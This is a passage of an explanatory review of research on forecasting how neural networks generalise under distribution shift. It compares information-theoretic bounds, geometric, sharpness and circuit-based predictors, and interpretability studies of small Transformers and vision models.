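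They tested this on handwritten digits, each partly covered by ten small, randomly placed squares. They trained classifiers with noise on the weights and a penalty on the information the weights contain about the training set, which in their theory also limits the information in the representation. To estimate I(z; n), the mutual information between the representation z and the pattern of squares n, they trained a second network to distinguish representations of images with a given pattern from representations of random images. If D is the probability this network assigns to "random", then log((1 − D)/D) estimates the log of how many times more likely z is for an image with that pattern than for a random image. The average over images with the pattern estimates the mutual information.

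A stronger penalty made the representation less informative about the squares, while its information about the digit stayed constant. Achille and Soatto note that the estimate comes with no guarantee of quality. For example, if the second network were too weak to detect the squares, the estimate would be zero even if the representation contained information about them.

### Why the bound is not a forecast

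Every quantity in the bound depends on the distribution of the data, and in the experiment the squares always came from the same distribution. Suppose a nuisance n takes the values 0 and 1 in training, and the network computes z = y for both. Then z is sufficient and I(z; n) is zero. But the same network might compute z = 1 whenever n is 2. With balanced labels, its accuracy at that unseen value would be 50 percent, and no measurement on the training distribution would detect this failure.

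Achille and Soatto say they do not explicitly assume that training and test data have the same distribution. They instead assume sufficiency, and acknowledge that it may be unattainable if the test distribution is entirely different. In the example, z is sufficient at 0 and 1 but not at 2, so the assumption fails at 2, where accuracy needs to be predicted.

Low nuisance information isn't necessary for good performance either, since the last layer can ignore the directions that represent a nuisance.

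I(z; x) is also hard to interpret for an ordinary trained network, which always computes the same z from the same x. If 50,000 images have 50,000 different representations, each representation identifies its image, so I(z; x) is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, whatever the network has learned. For continuous inputs, I(z; x) is usually infinite. Achille and Soatto avoid this problem by treating representations as random, for example through noise on the weights.

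The result then depends on the noise. If an activation follows a bell curve with 15 times the variance of the noise added to it, the noisy activation contains 2 bits about the original. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises this to almost 3 bits without changing the function the network computes. Two networks can therefore differ in I(z; x) because of how the researcher added noise.

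### The shape of familiar classes

Geometric measures avoid this problem because one can measure distances and dimensions in a deterministic representation. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on familiar data that predict later failures to generalise. They treated the representations of each class as a cloud of points and measured its shape.

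One simple measure is the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of the cloud along its i-th principal direction. It estimates how many dimensions the cloud occupies. Variances of 4 and 4 give a ratio of 2, while 7 and 1 give only 1.28.

Their preferred measures count only the variation that matters for separating classes. Suppose one projects the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. Then

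N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds, and R their effective radius, or spread relative to their centres. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network compresses the clouds without making them easier to separate.

For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing the effective dimension D from 9 to 4.5 reduces N from 10 to 5. A lower effective dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate.

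Chou and colleagues found the opposite when they tested networks on new classes. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and random seed. Every network correctly classified at least 99 percent of the training images and 88 to 95 percent of new ones. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the representations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, which do not overlap with the original ten. The table shows how each of two in-distribution measurements correlates with probe accuracy for two optimisers, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and AdamW.

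| | Test accuracy, SGD | Effective dimension, SGD | Test accuracy, AdamW | Effective dimension, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG-19 | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Effective dimension was a good predictor in all ten cases, whereas in-distribution accuracy was unreliable and sometimes correlated strongly in the wrong direction. Utility did about as well as effective dimension, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94. The participation ratio was less consistent, at 0.20 to 0.94. Simpler statistics did worse. Their correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.60 for the average angle between representations, from −0.12 to 0.92 for the average distance, and from about zero to 0.78 for sparsity, which the paper's formula defines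 as the share of nonzero activations.

A probe for new classes needs variation that the old task could ignore. If a network maps every cat to nearly the same point, it recognises cats easily, but a probe can't use its representation to distinguish lions from tigers. In a nuisance shift, the classes stay the same, so losing such variation may do no harm. Chou and colleagues also tested their networks under a nuisance shift, using CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog, changed brightness and other corruptions. The geometric result did not carry over, and in-distribution test accuracy was the strongest predictor, though not a fully reliable one.

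A high effective dimension doesn't always mean that a network will generalise well, even to new classes. Untrained networks also have a high effective dimension but generalise poorly. The measure is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar in-distribution accuracy.

### Choosing between two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues then compared an older and a newer set of published weights for each of 20 architectures pretrained on ImageNet. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers trained probes on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars and skin lesions, and predicted that the weights with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would do better. They made no prediction when the two measures disagreed or the differences were too small.

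The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 percent). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 percent of the time across all 20 architectures.

However, those 126 comparisons cover 14 architectures, and for 13 of them the geometric measures favoured the older weights. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67 percent. The measures outperformed this rule only because of one architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which they correctly favoured the newer weights on eight of nine datasets. The newer training recipes may reduce both dimension and transfer without one causing the other. Other geometric measures and pairs of measures were right 62 to 76 percent of the time, so the result isn't specific to effective dimension.

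### Forecasting robustness to corruption

For corrupted images, a useful predictor of accuracy has to do better than in-distribution accuracy. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compared many candidate predictors on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and other settings, then tested the networks on corrupted images and on sequences of small perturbations.

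One leading candidate was sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Achille and Soatto give an information-theoretic reason to consider it by proving that a flat (not sharp) minimum limits how much information the weights contain about the training set. Another candidate was the input gradient, which is how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image.

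Each measure had to choose one network from a set of candidates without using any shifted images. The goal was a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy after the shift. Nakai and colleagues scored each choice by its normalised regret,

(gap of chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap),

which is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst. The table shows averages over 26 sets of candidates.

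| How the network was chosen | Normalised regret |
|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness (best variant) | 0.132 |
| Smallest input gradient | 0.135 |
| Highest accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 |
| Lowest calibration error | 0.206 |
| At random | 0.394 |
| Lowest loss on clean validation images | 0.435 |

Sharpness and the input gradient did slightly better than validation accuracy, but the uncertainty is larger than the difference. The 95 percent interval is 0.08 to 0.19 for the best sharpness measure and 0.11 to 0.26 for validation accuracy. Validation loss did worse than a random choice, even though it is computed on the same images as validation accuracy. Loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so it can rank networks very differently from accuracy.

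A network whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent has a smaller gap than one that falls from 100 to 90, but it is less accurate after the shift. This matters less in the main analysis, which includes only networks with an average training loss of at most 0.01. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so these networks can misclassify at most 1.4 percent of their training images. Among them, a smaller gap should usually mean higher accuracy after the shift. However, Nakai and colleagues did not fix this threshold in advance, and some of their comparisons change without it.

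A measure that predicts accuracy well on average can still fail on particular comparisons. For one of the three architectures, many measures performed at chance level or worse when ranking networks that differed only in learning rate. They were more reliable for networks that differed only in weight decay. A developer tuning the learning rate therefore can't rely on a measure's average performance.

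### Circuits and changes of style

The measures so far summarise a representation or a loss. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a network's circuit, a graph of how its internal parts affect one another. It proposes two scores for vision transformers, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards. On average, the first score's correlation with accuracy after a shift was 13.4 percent better than that of existing predictors, and the second's was 34.1 percent better.

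The supplement to *Inside-Out* includes detailed results for PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each model was trained on one style and tested on another, which gives 12 combinations. For each combination, the table shows R², the share of the variation between models in accuracy under the shift that a predictor accounts for. The circuit score is the paper's DDBout version, and RankMe estimates how many dimensions a representation uses.

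| | Lowest R² | Average R² | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit score | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| RankMe | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Sharpness | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The circuit score predicted accuracy under the shift better than in-distribution accuracy did in 11 of the 12 combinations, usually by a moderate amount. Peng and colleagues designed the score for settings where unlabelled images from the new distribution are available, so its predictions don't rely on in-distribution data alone.

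Sharpness predicted accuracy well on corrupted images but barely predicted it here. A higher RankMe usually went with higher accuracy, but the relation reversed when models trained on photographs, cartoons or paintings were tested on sketches. This reversal, like the results of Chou and colleagues on corrupted images, suggests that the dimension of a representation is not a general sign of robustness to nuisance shifts.

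In-distribution accuracy looks more useful as a predictor than it may be in practice, because the models' pretraining varied. Some models started from random weights, while others were pretrained on ImageNet or on captioned web images. The randomly initialised models averaged 48 percent in-distribution and 20 percent after a change of style. Models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet averaged 97 and 68 percent, and OpenAI's CLIP models averaged 92 and 70 percent. In-distribution accuracy separates the weak models from the strong ones, but it ranks these two strong groups in the wrong order.

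To predict performance on unseen combinations of input components, *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) proposes measuring how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one component changes. The measure resembles the parallelism score, which compares the steps between classes under different conditions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate consistency by copying activations from one input's computation into another's. They prove that if the score on training data is at least M, the additional loss of performance on unseen combinations is at most proportional to 1 − M, apart from standard statistical terms. The bound would forecast performance on unseen combinations from familiar data, but its practical value depends on the constant of proportionality.

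### When in-distribution accuracy misleads

Many studies have found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better after a shift, but Teney, Lin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this relation can reverse on several real-world datasets. The benchmark in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) suggests that lessons about architecture drawn from in-distribution accuracy may not apply to accuracy after a shift. It also suggests that methods for scoring architectures without training them are much less reliable at predicting accuracy after a shift than at predicting in-distribution accuracy.

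A positive relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under a shift can also come from averaging over different kinds of test image. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) proposes a method for selecting subsets of a test set in which failures from spurious correlations are visible. Suppose, for example, that the usual background appears in 80 percent of test images. Model A gets 95 percent of these right but only 30 percent of the rest, for an average of 82 percent. Model B gets 90 and 45 percent, for an average of 81 percent. If A also has the higher in-distribution accuracy, that accuracy correctly predicts which model has the higher average, but A is much worse on the images where the background misleads.

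In-distribution accuracy cannot predict which networks will be more accurate under a shift when all of them score the same. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, deliberately created this situation by training networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses, on data that fitted two different rules. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, which means that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the first accepts ")(". Strings on which the rules disagree appeared only in the OOD test.

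This poses the same problem as the stars and moons example, where the training data couldn't determine which rule the network learned. It isn't strictly a nuisance shift, though, because changing the number of parentheses can change the correct answer.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers with different depths, numbers of attention heads, weight decay, starting weights and data orders. Their follow-up, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), reports that all the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy in-distribution, but on the OOD strings most fell into two groups, one that mainly counted and one that mainly checked the nesting. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the random seed as well as the settings. Weight decay made nesting more common in two-layer networks but counting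 more common in three-layer ones. LSTMs, which read their input one symbol at a time, consistently learned nesting.

A small third group of networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted an OOD string if it began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so the networks can't have relied on it in-distribution. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on strings like those in training.

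### Signs of the rule that a network has learned

Attention patterns on familiar strings distinguished these networks, although accuracy did not. In some Transformers, an attention head separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the OOD strings. Li and colleagues found a similar sign in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the same answer on all the training sentences. Models with a head that attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to use the correct rule on new sentences.

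Li and colleagues then tested whether these heads cause the behaviour they predict. They forced every head in the parentheses networks to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that had always attended more to the positions that violated the nesting rule became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Networks with heads that had switched between the two sets of positions, depending on how the string ended, became better at it, so this attention pattern had been hindering the behaviour it predicted. In the language models, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

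A property can therefore predict accuracy well without being a useful target for training. Increasing the second kind of attention probably wouldn't make a network follow the nesting rule more often, and might make it do so less often. Chou and colleagues suggest using their geometric measures to guide training, but haven't yet shown that raising a network's effective dimension improves its transfer.

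The intervention also reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, an experiment that removes part of a network and tests the network only in-distribution can miss parts that matter after a shift.

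This approach worked because Li and colleagues had hundreds of small networks and knew which rules to look for. Someone with a single large model has no population of networks to compare it with and no short list of possible rules.

### Large pretrained models and unusual poses

Findings from small networks may not hold in large pretrained ones. The geometric measures of Chou and colleagues were least successful on the two largest vision transformers. They correctly predicted whether the older or newer weights were better on four of nine datasets for one transformer, and on only one for the other. The transformer with four correct predictions had the largest difference in effective dimension of any architecture, 9.56 for the older weights and 6.49 for the newer ones, but neither set of weights was consistently better.

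Scale alone doesn't remove the problem with viewpoint either. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* showed that people did better than five large vision networks on unusual poses. People lost this advantage when they saw each picture only briefly, which suggests that they use the extra time for processing that a single pass through a network doesn't provide.

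In-distribution accuracy could hardly have predicted which of these networks would do best, because their scores on upright objects differed by at most two percentage points. As with the parentheses, an in-distribution test that every network passes gives almost no information about how they differ after a shift. A harder test on upright objects would help to separate them, but the PACS results show that ranking strong models by in-distribution accuracy can give the wrong order under a shift, even when their accuracies clearly differ.

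Among the 2024 vision-language models in the same comparison, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 also had trouble with unusual poses, but Gemini 1.5 was very robust. Large models can therefore overcome much of this problem. Gemini's weights and training data are not public, so outside researchers can't test whether it had a more invariant representation, had seen more unusual poses in training, or used its features differently.

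Newer models still have the problem, as Saxena and colleagues showed with flipped pictures. That test is less direct, though, because a flip turns the whole scene within the picture. An object in an unusual pose can also show surfaces that rarely appear in photographs, which is closer to the rotations in depth that small networks failed to handle.

None of the predictors above has passed a comparable test. Chou and colleagues studied new classes and corrupted images, Nakai and colleagues studied corruptions and small perturbations, and the PACS results concern changes of style. Sharpness predicted accuracy well under one of these shifts and failed under another, so a predictor's success on corrupted photographs is little reason to expect it to work on overturned chairs. The best way to predict robustness to pose is probably to measure accuracy on images in which the pose varies by a known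 amount.
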